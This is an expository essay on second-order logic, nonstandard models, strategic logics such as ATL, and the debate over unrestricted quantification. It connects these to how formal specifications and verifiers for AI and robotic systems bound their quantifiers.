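Full second-order logic has no complete proof system. Let π now stand for the second-order axioms for the natural numbers, with the usual equations for addition and multiplication, and let σ be any sentence of arithmetic. Since π has only one model up to isomorphism, σ is true of the natural numbers exactly when π → σ is valid, that is, true in every full model. Suppose a proof system proved all the valid sentences and no others, and a computer could check its proofs. The computer could then settle any question of arithmetic by going through all possible proofs in order of length until it found a proof of π → σ or π → ¬σ. Results of Gödel and Alfred Tarski from the early 1930s show that no computer can do this.

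Validity can also depend on unsettled questions in set theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's newer entry, *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019), constructs a second-order sentence that has a model if and only if the continuum hypothesis is true, meaning that no set is larger than the set of natural numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, neither prove nor refute this hypothesis if they are consistent. The second-order sentence contains no mathematical vocabulary, only variables, quantifiers and the usual connectives. W. V. Quine was referring to this kind of dependence when he described second-order logic as "set theory in sheep's clothing".

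Proof checkers avoid the difficulty by working with a fixed set of rules. The usual rules for second-order logic also hold under Henkin semantics and are complete for it, so they prove exactly what is true in every Henkin model. In *First Order Logic*, a post to a mailing list for logicians, Wehr (2013) made a similar point about type theories, the formal languages of many proof assistants. He wrote that, in that context, axiomatic type theories are a more convenient notation for first-order theories with several sorts of object.

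A designer who writes the induction axiom into such a checker can prove more theorems than in first-order arithmetic, because the comprehension axioms supply sets defined by quantifying over other sets. For example, the checker can prove that every Goodstein sequence, a sequence of numbers that typically grows enormously at first, eventually reaches 0. But everything the checker proves is still true in Henkin models with nonstandard plan lengths. If "the controller never presses the button" fails in one of those models, the checker will not find a proof, even though the claim follows from the axiom in the full sense the designer meant.

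### Yudkowsky and Landsburg on "all properties"

An exchange in 2012 addressed whether the designer can mean the axiom in the full sense. In *Logical Pinpointing*, Yudkowsky asks what makes "2 + 2 = 4" true, given that numbers have no location and don't cause anything. He imagines explaining numbers to a logician who has never heard of them. When told that 0 is a number and that every number has a successor, the logician suggests that 2 might equal 0. Further axioms rule out this and other loops back to earlier numbers, but they still allow extra chains, which the logician then rules out with second-order induction.

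The axioms now describe a single structure. Yudkowsky concludes that every meaningful statement about numbers is already true or false in that structure, and that studying numbers is equivalent to studying what follows from the axioms. He doesn't need further axioms to introduce addition, because a second-order sentence can quantify over every relation that behaves like addition.

The economist Steven Landsburg replied in a 2012 blog post, *Accounting for Numbers*. He agrees that the second-order axioms have a unique model but denies that this explains what numbers are. He sees logic as a mechanical way of drawing conclusions from the form of sentences, without regard to their meaning. No mechanical procedure yields all the consequences of second-order axioms, so finding them requires understanding what the sentences mean. On this view, Yudkowsky's explanation is backwards, because it tries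 to derive the meaning of "number" from inferences that depend on meaning.

Landsburg first wrote that no computer can check second-order proofs. He later corrected this in a comment, collected in *All of StevenLandsburg's Comments + Replies*, saying that proof checkers can exist, but only for systems that miss some logical consequences. The correction doesn't affect his argument, because Yudkowsky's conclusion was about everything that follows from the axioms, including the consequences those systems miss.

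Landsburg also objects that the uniqueness of the model is itself a theorem, and that proving it takes a good deal of set theory. Yudkowsky is therefore explaining numbers in terms of sets, and Landsburg sees no reason to think sets are easier to understand. People studied numbers for thousands of years before anyone had a theory of sets. He prefers to say that numbers exist independently of us and that we know them by intuition.

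Landsburg's readers found difficulties with this too. One, Keshav Srinivasan, pointed out that second-order axioms also fix the real numbers up to isomorphism, and that the natural numbers and the reals can each be defined from the other. He asked why Landsburg thought people share one idea of the natural numbers but not of the reals. Another reader asked how Landsburg could know that other people intuit the same numbers he does, when people can exchange only symbols.

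Yudkowsky's *Second-Order Logic* takes up the same disagreement in a dialogue. The sceptic says that the power of second-order logic depends on faith that "all properties" covers every property. The other speaker answers that he expects never to see a physical machine halt if it searches for a contradiction in first-order arithmetic, yet first-order arithmetic can't rule out that it halts at a nonstandard time. The sceptic replies that first-order set theory can, because it proves that arithmetic is consistent. But the sceptic also doesn't expect to see a machine halt if it searches for a contradiction in set theory. The second speaker argues that anyone who keeps moving to a stronger theory is assuming all along that only ordinary times occur.

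This speaker also argues from simplicity. The schema is an infinite list of axioms, and it would be odd if time obeyed all of them for no common reason. An AI that could express the single axiom would have a short hypothesis that explains the whole list. The sceptic answers that one can also design an AI to learn computable lists of axioms, and that believing in the full range of properties may just be how it feels to reason inside a first-order set theory. When asked how to build an AI that reasons the way he describes, the second speaker says he is still working on it.

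Yudkowsky is right that the axioms have only one model if "all properties" has its full meaning. He also gives a good reason to think that people who reject the full meaning rely on something like it when they make predictions. But Landsburg is right that someone who doesn't yet know which properties there are can't find out from the axiom. His preferred alternative, an appeal to intuition, is no better, since it gives two people who disagree no way to settle the matter.

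The induction axiom can sometimes show that two people mean different things by "number". Suppose two engineers accept that a set contains 0 and the successor of each of its members, but one of them claims that some numbers lie outside it. The axiom implies that such a set contains every number, so he is using "number" for something else. The engineers only have to agree that this particular set exists, not on what all the sets are.

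A result called internal categoricity makes this more precise and partly answers the complaint about set theory. It can be proved within the second-order system itself that any two structures satisfying the axioms for the numbers are isomorphic, so every Henkin model contains at most one such structure up to isomorphism. But the proof doesn't show that the numbers of one Henkin model are isomorphic to those of another. Väänänen (2012), in *Second Order Logic or Set Theory?*, analyses internal categoricity and concludes that it is very difficult to see any real difference between founding mathematics on second-order logic and founding it on set theory.

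Little of this changes what a verifier does, since both camps accept the same checked proofs. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that, in practice, an AI could avoid the dispute by proving only that its algorithms work for some enormous but fixed number of steps. This removes nonstandard lengths, as the limit of 1,000 steps did above, but it doesn't establish that the algorithms work forever. Other readers noted that no general method can compute, for every program, a number of steps after which the program, if still running, will never stop.

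### Plans as objects in the situation calculus

The situation calculus, which John McCarthy introduced in the 1960s for reasoning about actions, represents finite plans as objects. S₀ is the initial situation, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. A situation is a history of actions. For example, do(strike match, do(open tap, S₀)) is the situation in which the robot has opened the tap and then struck a match. "In every situation the cupboard is locked" is a claim about every finite plan, and it needs only a first-order quantifier over situations.

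Stray histories can get in, just as nonstandard numbers did. Suppose the cupboard is locked in S₀ and no action unlocks it. It seems to follow that it is always locked. But the axioms so far allow an extra chain of situations, without a beginning, in which the cupboard has been unlocked all along. No action in that chain unlocks it, so the chain obeys every rule about what actions do. Raymond Reiter excluded such chains with a second-order induction axiom:

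∀P [(P(S₀) ∧ ∀a ∀s (P(s) → P(do(a, s)))) → ∀s P(s)].

Under full semantics, P can be the property of being reachable from S₀ by finitely many actions, and the axiom then implies that there are no other situations. To prove that the cupboard stays locked, one takes P(s) to be "the cupboard is locked in s". This holds in S₀ and every action preserves it, so it holds in all situations. A single instance of a first-order schema would be enough for this proof.

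A planner can ignore the induction axiom, but a verifier that has to show that no plan does damage often can't. Suppose the theory with the induction axiom implies that some plan puts ten plates in the rack. A model of the other axioms may contain stray situations, but if we delete them, what remains satisfies the induction axiom too and so contains a situation with ten plates in the rack. That situation was also in the original model, so the other axioms alone imply that such a plan exists. This argument assumes that the goal concerns one situation at a time, as ten plates in the rack does.

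The situation calculus is mainly a language for proofs, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a claim follows from a theory written in it. If the robot has finitely many actions, and finitely many yes-or-no facts fully describe each situation, we can turn the theory into a finite graph of states and search it. Checking that the cupboard stays locked then takes time proportional to the size of the graph, though n facts can produce 2ⁿ states.

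### Strategies of a coalition

A situation records what has happened, but a policy also specifies what to do in histories that never occur. Logics of strategic ability quantify over policies, called strategies, usually on a finite graph of states. Model checking determines whether a formula is true of such a graph.

Two robots are carrying a table along a corridor where a person is walking. In state L the person is on the left, and in state R the person is on the right. At each step, each robot chooses a side to go to and the person chooses where to be next, all at the same time. If both robots go to the side where the person isn't, they get past, and the person's choice determines the next state. Any other combination of moves leads to Crash, a state with no way out.

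Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), due to Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman, can say that the robots are able to avoid a crash forever:

⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ G ¬Crash.

G means "at every step from now on", and ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ means that robots 1 and 2 have strategies that secure what follows, whatever everyone else does. Written out, this is a second-order claim,

∃F₁ ∃F₂ ∀r (r is a run in which the robots follow F₁ and F₂ → r never reaches Crash),

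where F₁ and F₂ are functions from histories to moves. The claim is true in both L and R, because each robot can always go to the side opposite the person. The same claim about robot 1 alone, ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ G ¬Crash, is false, since robot 2 can cause a crash by going to the wrong side.

This game has uncountably many strategies, because the histories have no maximum length. Instead of checking each strategy, the model checker starts with {L, R}, the states other than Crash, and removes any state in which the coalition has no joint move that is certain to keep the next state in the set. It repeats this until nothing changes. If the coalition is both robots, L and R remain, because the robots can both go right in L and both go left in R. If the coalition is robot 1 alone, each of its moves can lead to Crash from either state, so the checker removes both states. The checker can work with moves instead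 of functions on histories because a strategy that depends only on the current state is enough here.

Checking an ATL formula takes time proportional to the number of transitions in the graph multiplied by the length of the formula. The number of transitions can be large, because k players with two moves each have up to 2ᵏ combinations of moves in every state.

ATL pairs each strategy quantifier with a single goal, such as always avoiding something or eventually reaching something. It can say that the robots are able to avoid crashes forever and that they are able to deliver the table. But they might do the first by standing still and the second by taking risks, and have no strategy that does both. The extension ATL* can demand both from the same strategies:

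⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ (G ¬Crash ∧ F Delivered),

where F in front of Delivered means "at some step". Strategies may now have to remember part of the history, and in the worst case the cost is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

Strategy Logic, which Krishnendu Chatterjee, Henzinger and Nir Piterman introduced for two players, and Fabio Mogavero, Aniello Murano and Moshe Vardi later extended to any number, has variables for strategies. A formula first quantifies over strategies and then assigns them to players. For the corridor one can write

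∃x ∀y (1, x)(2, x)(person, y) G ¬Crash.

There is a strategy x that avoids a crash when both robots use it, whatever strategy y the person uses. One such x is "go to the side opposite the person", so the two robots can run the same program. ATL can't express this claim because it doesn't name strategies and so can't require two players to share one.

| Logic | What it can say about strategies | Cost of model checking when players see the whole state |
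|---|---|---|
| ATL | A coalition can secure one simple goal | Proportional to transitions × formula length |
| ATL* | A coalition can secure a combination of goals with one set of strategies | Doubly exponential in formula length |
| Strategy Logic | Any order of "for all" and "there is" over named strategies | A tower of exponentials that grows with the alternations of quantifiers |

Strategy Logic also makes it easy to write a requirement that no robot can meet. In ∀y ∃x, as in matching pennies, the robots' strategy x may depend on all of the person's strategy y, including what the person will do later, but the robots see only the person's past moves.

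All three problems are decidable, although full second-order logic is not, because the strategies are defined on a tree of histories generated by a finite graph. A strategy can be described by marking each history with a move, which amounts to choosing sets of histories. Second-order logic that quantifies over sets but not over relations or functions is called monadic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this restriction gives many important decidable theories, and the theory of such trees is one of them.

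Decidability depends on what the players can see. Suppose robot 2 walks backwards and can't see the person. Its strategy must give the same move after any two histories that look the same to it. Even if robot 2 knows that the person starts on the left, it can't tell L from R after one step, so the person can always be on the side robot 2 chooses. ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ G ¬Crash is now false in L, although the graph hasn't changed.

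The answer is easy to find in this small game, but in general no algorithm can decide every ATL formula when a coalition has two or more members who see different things and remember everything they have seen (perfect recall). Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman reported this result, and Cătălin Dima and Ferucio Tiplea published a full proof in 2011. They reduce the question of whether a Turing machine runs forever, which no algorithm can decide in general, to ATL model checking. They do this by building a game that the coalition can win exactly when the machine never halts, so an algorithm for the games would also decide whether the machine runs forever. A player must act the same way after histories that look the same to that player. This condition connects distant branches of the tree, and the monadic logic of the tree cannot express such connections.

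Decidability can be restored in several ways. One is to limit the problem to a single robot. Even with perfect recall, this case is decidable because the checker can track the set of states that are possible given the robot's history, though there can be up to 2ⁿ such sets for n states. Another is to allow only memoryless strategies, which base each move on the current observation alone. A finite graph has finitely many of these, so the checker could in principle try them all.

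Finding a memoryless strategy that avoids a crash is a problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. This agrees with Ronald Fagin's theorem, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the properties in NP over finite structures are exactly those definable by a sentence with existential second-order quantifiers followed by a first-order formula. If no memoryless strategy works, the robots may still have one that uses memory.

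## Whether a quantifier can range over absolutely everything

The two robots' strategies form a set that excludes many things, including the table the robots are carrying. But some statements seem to be about absolutely everything. Someone who says that the empty set has no members means that absolutely nothing is a member of it. A philosopher who claims that everything is concrete can't dismiss the number 7 as a counterexample by saying she wasn't talking about numbers. Florio (2014) uses both claims as examples in *Unrestricted Quantification*, a survey of the debate.

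Absolutism is the view that a quantifier can range over absolutely everything, and relativism is its denial. Following Agustín Rayo and Gabriel Uzquiano, Florio separates the question of whether there is a domain that contains absolutely everything from the question of whether, if there is, people can pick it out with their words. Absolutism requires a yes to both questions, so a no to either is enough for relativism.

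### Russell's argument

The naive principle of set formation, which seems natural, is that every condition defines a set whose members are exactly the things that meet it. For example, "x is a plate" defines the set of plates. Bertrand Russell applied the principle to the condition "x is not a member of itself". Every plate meets this condition, and so does the set of plates, because that set is not a plate.

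1. By the naive principle, there is a set r such that ∀x (x ∈ r ↔ x ∉ x).
2. If ∀x ranges over absolutely everything, it ranges over r.
3. The formula in line 1 then holds when x is r, so r ∈ r ↔ r ∉ r.
4. So r is a member of itself exactly if it isn't, which is a contradiction.

Absolutists respond by giving up the naive principle. They hold that the condition "x is not a member of itself" defines no set. Relativists keep the principle and conclude that ∀x did not range over everything, because r exists outside its domain. They read the principle as

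∃⁺y ∀x (x ∈ y ↔ x ∉ x),

where ∃⁺ ranges over a larger domain than ∀x does.

Suppose a domain contains only a cup and a plate. Neither is a member of itself, so the domain's Russell set r is {cup, plate}. No contradiction follows, because r is a third thing outside the domain. We can add r, but the new domain has a different Russell set, {cup, plate, r}, which is outside that domain. Relativists think that every domain has a Russell set outside it. Absolutists agree about the cup and the plate, but deny that a domain of everything has a Russell set.

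Absolutists then have to explain which conditions define sets. They commonly appeal to the iterative conception, on which sets form in stages, each one after all of its members. No set is then a member of itself, so r would have to contain every set. But no stage comes after all the sets, so r never forms.

A relativist can ask why the sets don't form a further set, when a cup and a plate do. The philosopher Øystein Linnebo clarifies the disagreement by splitting the naive principle in two. The first part is that if anything meets a condition, then there are some things that are exactly the things meeting it. The second is that any things whatever form a set. Florio describes absolutists as likely to accept the first part and reject the second, whereas Linnebo rejects the first and accepts the second.

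Some absolutists say that the Russell condition defines a proper class, a collection that is not a set. This gives them a substitute for r, but Charles Parsons objected that proper classes look just like another layer of sets. Ernst Zermelo had proposed in 1930 that they are. On his view, a collection too large to be a set in one model of set theory is an ordinary set in the next, and the series of models has no end. Russell's argument also applies to classes themselves. Florio and Shapiro (2014) point out in *Set Theory, Type Theory, and Absolute Generality* that a believer in proper classes must either explain why the classes do not form a collection or give up absolutism about classes. George Boolos avoided the difficulty by rejecting proper classes. He took set theory to be about absolutely all collections, so he held that there are no collections other than sets.

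### Ordinals and indefinite extensibility

A second paradox, due to Cesare Burali-Forti, concerns positions in a line. A well-ordering is an ordering in which every non-empty part has a first member. Ordinal numbers represent the positions in well-orderings: first, second, third and so on, then a position after all the finite ones, then one after that. The ordinals are themselves well-ordered. Suppose we can quantify over all of them, and imagine a cup placed after all of them in a line. The extended line is well-ordered too, so some ordinal should represent the cup's position, but every ordinal already represents an earlier position.

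Much longer orderings are just as easy to define. Florio and Shapiro order pairs of ordinals by their first entries and, where those are equal, by their second. The result is like the whole series of ordinals repeated once for each ordinal. An absolutist has to say that these orderings are well-defined but that no ordinal measures their length.

Michael Dummett concluded that some concepts are indefinitely extensible. Given any definite totality of things that fall under such a concept, we can use that totality to describe a larger one whose members also fall under the concept. "Ordinal" and "set" seem to be such concepts, but "shop on this street" is not, because we can't use a list of the shops there to define another one.

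Much of Dummett's argument depends on what "definite" means. Georg Cantor, who invented the transfinite numbers, held that any definite succession of them without a greatest member has a next number after it. If all the numbers made up a definite succession, there would be a number greater than every number, including itself. Yet Cantor also thought, at least at times, that the numbers belong to a fixed and fully determined universe. Florio and Shapiro suggest that, with hindsight, we can take "definite" to mean that the numbers form a set. Cantor's principle is then true in modern set theory, and absolutists can accept it. Dummett's argument therefore persuades only someone who already thinks that any things we can quantify over form a definite totality in the sense his definition needs.

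### Arguments from meaning

Relativists have also argued that even if a domain of everything exists, nobody can pick it out. One argument relies on a version of the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem. If a theory in an ordinary first-order language is true when its quantifiers range over everything, it is also true on some interpretation with a smaller domain, so nothing the absolutist asserts in that language rules out the smaller domain. Shaughan Lavine describes a stronger reading of the theorem, on which nobody can even form the intention to quantify over everything.

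Vann McGee replied that we treat our rules of inference as open-ended. From "everything is F" we are prepared to infer "a is F" for any name a, including names that nobody has introduced yet. If the domain left something out, someone could name it and the rule might fail. Lavine and others have criticized this reply. But the relativist's argument also applies to the ordinary natural numbers, which first-order theories don't single out either, and most people would not conclude that nobody can mean them.

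Another argument against quantifying over absolutely everything starts from counting. The question "How many things are in this drawer?" has no answer until someone settles whether to count spoons, or handles and bowls separately, or atoms. Dummett held that a domain needs a general term, such as "spoon", that comes with a standard for when we have the same one again. "Thing" and "object" may not supply such a standard. An absolutist might answer that "everything is identical to itself" seems clear without any counting. Florio reports that philosophers have generally given this argument less weight than the paradoxes.

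### Can a relativist state relativism?

In his paper "Everything" (2003), Timothy Williamson argued that relativists have trouble saying what they believe. The obvious statement is that every domain leaves something out:

∀d ∃x (x is not in d).

The quantifiers in this sentence have their own domain, d*. If ∀d covers d*, the sentence implies that there is something that is not in d*. But "there is" ranges over d*, so that thing is also in d*, which is a contradiction. If ∀d does not cover d*, the sentence does not cover every domain, and it leaves open whether d*, or some other domain, contains everything.

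David Lewis had made a similar complaint about anyone who declares that we never quantify over absolutely everything: "Lo, he violates his own stricture in the act of proclaiming it!" Absolutists have a milder difficulty. Krämer (2017), in *Everything, and then some*, notes that "I am now quantifying over absolutely everything" is true no matter who says it, because "absolutely everything" covers whatever the speaker's quantifier ranges over. A relativist can therefore agree with the sentence, but if absolutism is true, nothing prevents it from meaning what the absolutist intends. Russo, in *Absolute Generality as a Higher-Order Identity*, contrasts this with the relativist's position, because if relativism is true, it isn't clear that the relativist's words can express it.

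Williamson also complained that relativists misinterpret people. Krämer illustrates this with a conversation in which a metaphysician makes a claim about everything and a relativist asks about the things outside his domain. The metaphysician says he meant those too. The relativist then takes him to be speaking of a larger domain and asks what lies outside that one, and they can go on forever.

These arguments don't show that relativism is false, because a relativist can decline to state any general thesis and instead derive contradictions from what absolutists say. But defending relativism as a theory requires a way to state it, and relativists have proposed several.

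### "Any", schemas and possible domains

Russell (1908) distinguished "any" from "all". He allowed "p is true or false, where p is any proposition", but not "all propositions are true or false". A statement with "all" makes a single claim about a totality, while one with "any" leaves a blank for the reader to fill. Parsons and Michael Glanzberg apply a similar idea to quantifiers, which they think can be reinterpreted over different domains. Lavine uses schemas. The relativist offers the template "there is something not in d" and is prepared to assert it for any domain d that someone specifies. As with the induction schema for arithmetic, accepting each instance does not require a single sentence about all of them.

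The drawback is that one can't put a schema inside a larger sentence. Russo considers a relativist who wants to deny that a particular quantifier ∀ is absolutely general. If absolute generality means that every instance of "if X is a quantifier, ∀ is at least as general as X" is true, the relativist has to deny a schema. The relativist can't deny every instance, because ∀ is at least as general as itself. Denying only some instance requires either saying which one or quantifying over instances. The relativist also wants to deny that any quantifier is absolutely general, which would take a second schema containing the denial of the first.

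Kit Fine uses possibility instead. On his account, whatever objects there are, there could be a further set-like object that has exactly those objects as members. Here "could" refers to ways of extending the interpretation of our words to cover more objects, not to other ways events might have gone. The relativist's claim is then that, necessarily, for every domain, there could be a domain that contains something more. Williamson's dilemma doesn't apply directly, because what follows "could" is evaluated under an extended interpretation, whose quantifiers have a larger domain.

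Florio mentions the worry that this makes Fine an unorthodox absolutist, because "necessarily, for every" seems to express the generality that the absolutist wanted "for every" to express. Russo has a different objection. We can join "every cow" and "every cat" into "every cow and cat", which is at least as general as either. If we could join all universal quantifiers this way, the result would be at least as general as any of them. This combination seems to be a quantifier itself, and adding "necessarily" and "possibly" does not get rid of it.

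Russo's own proposal states relativism without quantifying over quantifiers. "To be a whale is to be a swimming mammal" implies that any given whale is a mammal, but it seems to state an identity between properties, not a fact about each whale. Similarly, a relativist can say that to be a quantifier is to be a quantifier that is not absolutely general. Russo claims to prove that this form of relativism is consistent. A relativist who adopts it concedes that there is some maximally general way to speak about quantifiers, though not one that uses a quantifier. That might satisfy an absolutist who cares about generality but not about which grammatical device achieves it.

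### Domains that are not sets

Absolutists also have to explain what their quantifiers mean. In standard semantics the domain is a set, and no set contains everything, so no standard model matches what an absolutist intends. Absolutists answer with the plural account of domains, on which a quantifier ranges over some things that need not form a single object. For example, we can speak of the plates in a rack without assuming an extra object, the collection of plates. In the same way, an absolutist can quantify over all things without assuming an object that collects them.

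The alternative is to treat the domain as a property, meaning a value of a second-order variable. Everything is identical to itself, so the property of being self-identical can serve as the domain of an unrestricted quantifier. The property is not an object, so it does not have to be one of the things the quantifier ranges over.

Williamson has an argument that shows why absolutists need to treat interpretations in the same way. Krämer sets it out roughly as follows. Let P be a predicate of some language. It seems that we can interpret P by any meaningful condition F, so that for some interpretation i,

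∀x (P applies to x under i ↔ F(x)).

Let F(x) be the condition that P does not apply to x under x, and let i be an interpretation under which P applies to exactly the things that satisfy F. If interpretations are objects and ∀x ranges over everything, then x can be i itself. P then applies to i under i if and only if it does not, which is a contradiction. The argument doesn't use sets, so a theory of which conditions define sets doesn't avoid the contradiction.

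A relativist says that i lies outside the domain. Williamson instead concludes that interpretations are not objects. He replaces i with a second-order variable I, which occupies the place of a predicate. "P applies to I under I" is then ungrammatical, because a second-order variable can't take the place of an object's name. Williamson can therefore keep the principle that P can take any condition as its meaning, and the contradiction can't arise.

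This defence rules out the easy reading of ∃X as "there is a property". That reading brings back the problem, because "the property of being wise" is a noun phrase, which names an object. The defence also needs more than second-order logic. Describing every interpretation of a second-order language requires third-order variables, which occupy the place of expressions that apply to predicates, such as "something is …". Describing every interpretation of a third-order language requires fourth-order variables, and so on for each higher order.

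Glanzberg objects that people can't learn the hierarchy's languages beyond perhaps the first few levels. Another objection is that an absolutist who uses the hierarchy can quantify over each level but never over all levels at once. Florio gives the example "no domain is empty", which the absolutist can state for the domains of each order but not for domains in general. The relativist has a very similar difficulty in speaking about every domain.

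### Beyond the finite orders

In *Hierarchies Ontological and Ideological* (2012), Linnebo and Rayo argue from two principles that absolutists can't stop at the finite orders. The first, Semantic Optimism, holds that for any language, we should be able to state a theory of all its possible interpretations. Given absolutism, a language of one order can't do this for languages of the same order, so absolutists who accept the principle must move from each order to a higher one. The second, Union, holds that if we accept all the languages below some limit, we should also accept a language that pools their vocabularies, because it contains nothing new.

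Semantic Optimism takes us to every finite order, and Union then gives us a language with variables of all finite orders. A theory of that language's interpretations needs variables of an infinite order. Continuing in this way gives at least as many orders as there are ordinals. Linnebo and Rayo acknowledge that no human could use most of these languages. They also doubt that the hierarchy of orders differs much from the hierarchy of sets, which matters because absolutists rely on the difference.

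If the two hierarchies are so alike, and it is natural to regard the hierarchy of orders as open-ended, then perhaps the hierarchy of sets is open-ended too. Florio and Shapiro reply in the journal *Mind* that this argument gives absolutists about sets no new reason to change their minds. If Union applied to any languages whatever, we could pool all the legitimate languages into one, and Semantic Optimism would then require a further language missing from the pool. This is the Burali-Forti paradox again. Linnebo and Rayo avoid it by limiting Union, in effect, to sets of languages. But absolutists about sets can accept that limit, just as they accept Cantor's principle when "definite" means "forming a set". In *Reply to Florio and Shapiro* (2014), Linnebo and Rayo aim to clarify and reinforce their argument.

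Krämer finds a different problem in the infinite orders. A variable of the first infinite order has no order immediately below it, so Williamson lets it apply to expressions of every finite order. Logicians call such variables cumulative. Once they are available, we can define a relation ≡ that behaves like identity but can hold between an object and a property. Krämer shows that

∃Y ∀x ¬(Y ≡ x),

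meaning that some property is not identical, in this extended sense, to any object.

The proof follows Russell. Let R be the property an object has when it lacks every property it is identical to. If R were identical to some object r, then r would have R exactly if it lacked R, which is a contradiction. Williamson had argued that properties don't threaten the generality of first-order quantifiers because it is ungrammatical to ask whether a property is one of the objects. Cumulative variables let us ask this, and the proof shows that some properties are not objects. Krämer concludes that the view keeps the letter of absolutism but undermines much of its spirit.

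How serious this is depends on what absolute generality is for. In *Two conceptions of absolute generality*, Florio and Jones (2023) distinguish two aims, maximal inclusiveness and maximal strength. A domain is maximally inclusive if no other domain contains everything in it and something more. It is maximally strong for a generalisation if it contains everything that can meaningfully be said to be a counterexample to that generalisation.

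They illustrate the difference with a view on which only concrete things can meaningfully be said to have a location. On that view, a domain of all concrete things is maximally strong for "everything is located". Numbers lie outside it, but "the number 7 is not located" is meaningless, so 7 is not a counterexample. The same domain is not maximally strong for "everything is identical to itself", which applies to numbers too.

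If each order of property can apply only to the order just below, the two conceptions coincide. They differ in the cumulative hierarchy, where Florio and Jones argue that maximally strong domains exist but maximally inclusive ones do not. They consider strength more valuable, because adding things that can't be counterexamples makes no difference to whether a generalisation is true. Tim Button and Rob Trueman object that it is misleading to call a domain absolute when it is absolute only for a certain generalisation. Florio and Jones reply that the domain is relative in this way but the generality is not, since the domain leaves out no possible counterexample. Their reply assumes some limit on what each property can meaningfully apply to. If every property can meaningfully apply to everything of every order, a version of Russell's paradox rules out maximally strong domains as well.

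### What this means for specifications

The debate concerns language and mathematics, so extending it to AI specifications requires inference. The distinction between strength and inclusiveness applies well. A rule that every motor command must stay below a force limit needs a domain that contains every motor command, but leaving out the number 7 or the set of all plates does not weaken the rule.

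Suppose the specifier codes the actions as members of a set A and uses the earlier constraint, ∀a ∈ A (Does(a) → Safe(a)). Russell's reasoning then shows only that the set of members of A that are not members of themselves lies outside A. This is not a contradiction, because A was not assumed to contain every set. Plans, policies and sets of policies over A also form sets. Absolutists and relativists will agree about whether the formula is true, as long as Does and Safe don't contain unrestricted quantifiers. If "safe" means "has no harmful consequence of any kind", the specifier has given a domain for the actions but not for the consequences.

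First-order proofs don't depend on the dispute either. Georg Kreisel argued that ignoring domains too large to be sets does not affect which first-order sentences follow from which. If a conclusion follows over every domain that is a set, then by the completeness theorem it has a proof. The rules of proof preserve truth over any domain, so the conclusion also follows when the domain is absolutely everything. This argument does not show that a specification's axioms are true of everything. Even if absolutism is correct, the specifier still has to decide whether motor heat counts as an action.

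The paradoxes become relevant when a specification refers to totalities that may not form sets. Suppose a specification requires a system to take every fact into account, and suppose that all facts form a set F. Choose one fact f. For each subset S of F, there is a fact about whether f belongs to S, and the facts for different subsets are presumably different. So there are at least as many facts as subsets of F. But a set always has more subsets than members (Cantor's theorem), so F can't exist. Patrick Grim published a similar argument about truths in 1984. An absolutist can say that we may still speak of all the facts, although they form no set, while a relativist says that any domain of facts leaves some out. On either view, the designer has no set of all facts to build into a model.

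"Every consequence of the action" causes no difficulty if a consequence is a later state in a world model whose states form a set. If a consequence is any fact that holds because of the action, including facts about collections of those facts, the same difficulty may arise. The specifier can avoid it by limiting the requirement to facts expressible in some fixed language, since the sentences of such a language can be listed, as programs can.

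The same point applies to "every specification". If specifications are texts in a fixed language, they form a set, and quantifying over them is safe. But what the texts mean can still lead to a contradiction. Suppose a specification requires a reviewing program to approve exactly those specifications that do not require approval of themselves. Then this specification requires approval of itself if and only if it does not. This is Russell's argument with "requires approval of" in place of "has as a member".

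Self-reference can also leave a requirement empty without making it contradictory. Suppose the twelfth requirement on a list is that the system meets every requirement on the list, including the twelfth. If the system meets the other eleven, we can consistently say either that it meets the twelfth or that it doesn't, so a verifier has no basis for choosing. The specifier can remove the problem by limiting the twelfth requirement to the other eleven, or more generally by arranging specifications in levels and letting each refer only to those below it.

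Two theories that are each consistent alone can also conflict when their quantifiers are unrestricted. Florio describes Uzquiano's result about a standard second-order set theory and a theory of parts and wholes. In the theory of parts, any collection of atoms makes up exactly one object, so n atoms yield 2ⁿ − 1 objects. The set theory requires an infinite total number of objects that can't arise this way, so the two theories can't both be about absolutely everything. A designer who needs both can give each its own domain, with one quantifier for sets and another for physical parts.

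## How proof assistants and model checkers bound their quantifiers

On paper, a designer can choose whether to give each quantifier its own domain, but most verification software requires one. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are proof assistants, in which a person writes a proof, often with automatic help, and a small program checks every step. In both, every expression has a type, such as number, string or file. A quantifier must name its variable's type unless the software can infer it from the rest of the formula.

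The rule "no command deletes a protected file" might become

∀ (s : State) (c : Command) (f : File), Protected s f ∧ Present s f → Present (run c s) f.

For every state s of the computer, every command c and every file f, if f is protected and present in s, then f is still present after the computer runs c. The domains are the types State, Command and File, and the specifier has to define them before Lean will accept the formula. She might say that a command has one of these forms:

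- write f t, which replaces the contents of file f with the text t
- delete f, which removes f unless it is protected
- c then d, which runs command c and afterwards command d.

This is an inductive definition, so something is a command only if one can build it from these forms in finitely many steps. There are infinitely many commands, because texts can have any length and "then" can join any two commands, but none of them formats the disk. If the real computer can format its disk, the protected file may disappear even if the theorem is true. The theorem also allows a command to replace a protected file's contents with an empty text, because the file is still present afterward.

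Types differ from sets in what can be stated about membership. In Lean, "7 is a command" is ill-formed rather than false, much like the sentences that Williamson's second-order variables make ungrammatical, so the software rejects it before anyone tries to prove it.

### Why there is no type of all types

Types themselves have types in Lean and Rocq, but a type of all types, including itself, would lead to a contradiction, so a specifier who wants to quantify over everything cannot rely on one. Per Martin-Löf included such a type in an early version of his type theory in 1971, and Jean-Yves Girard then showed the contradiction.

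Russell's argument doesn't carry over directly, because "x is not a member of itself" is not a formula in type theory. Girard's paradox resembles the Burali-Forti paradox about ordinals instead. In outline:

1. Let W be the type of all well-orderings. Each member of W consists of a type and a well-ordering of that type.
2. Call A shorter than B if A has the same shape as the part of B that lies before some member of B. If we treat orderings of the same shape as one, this relation arranges W itself in a well-ordering, Ω.
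3. If the type of all types contains W, then Ω is a member of W.
4. Every member A of W is shorter than Ω, because the members of W that come before A, taken in order, have the same shape as A.
5. Ω is therefore shorter than itself, which is impossible for a well-ordering.

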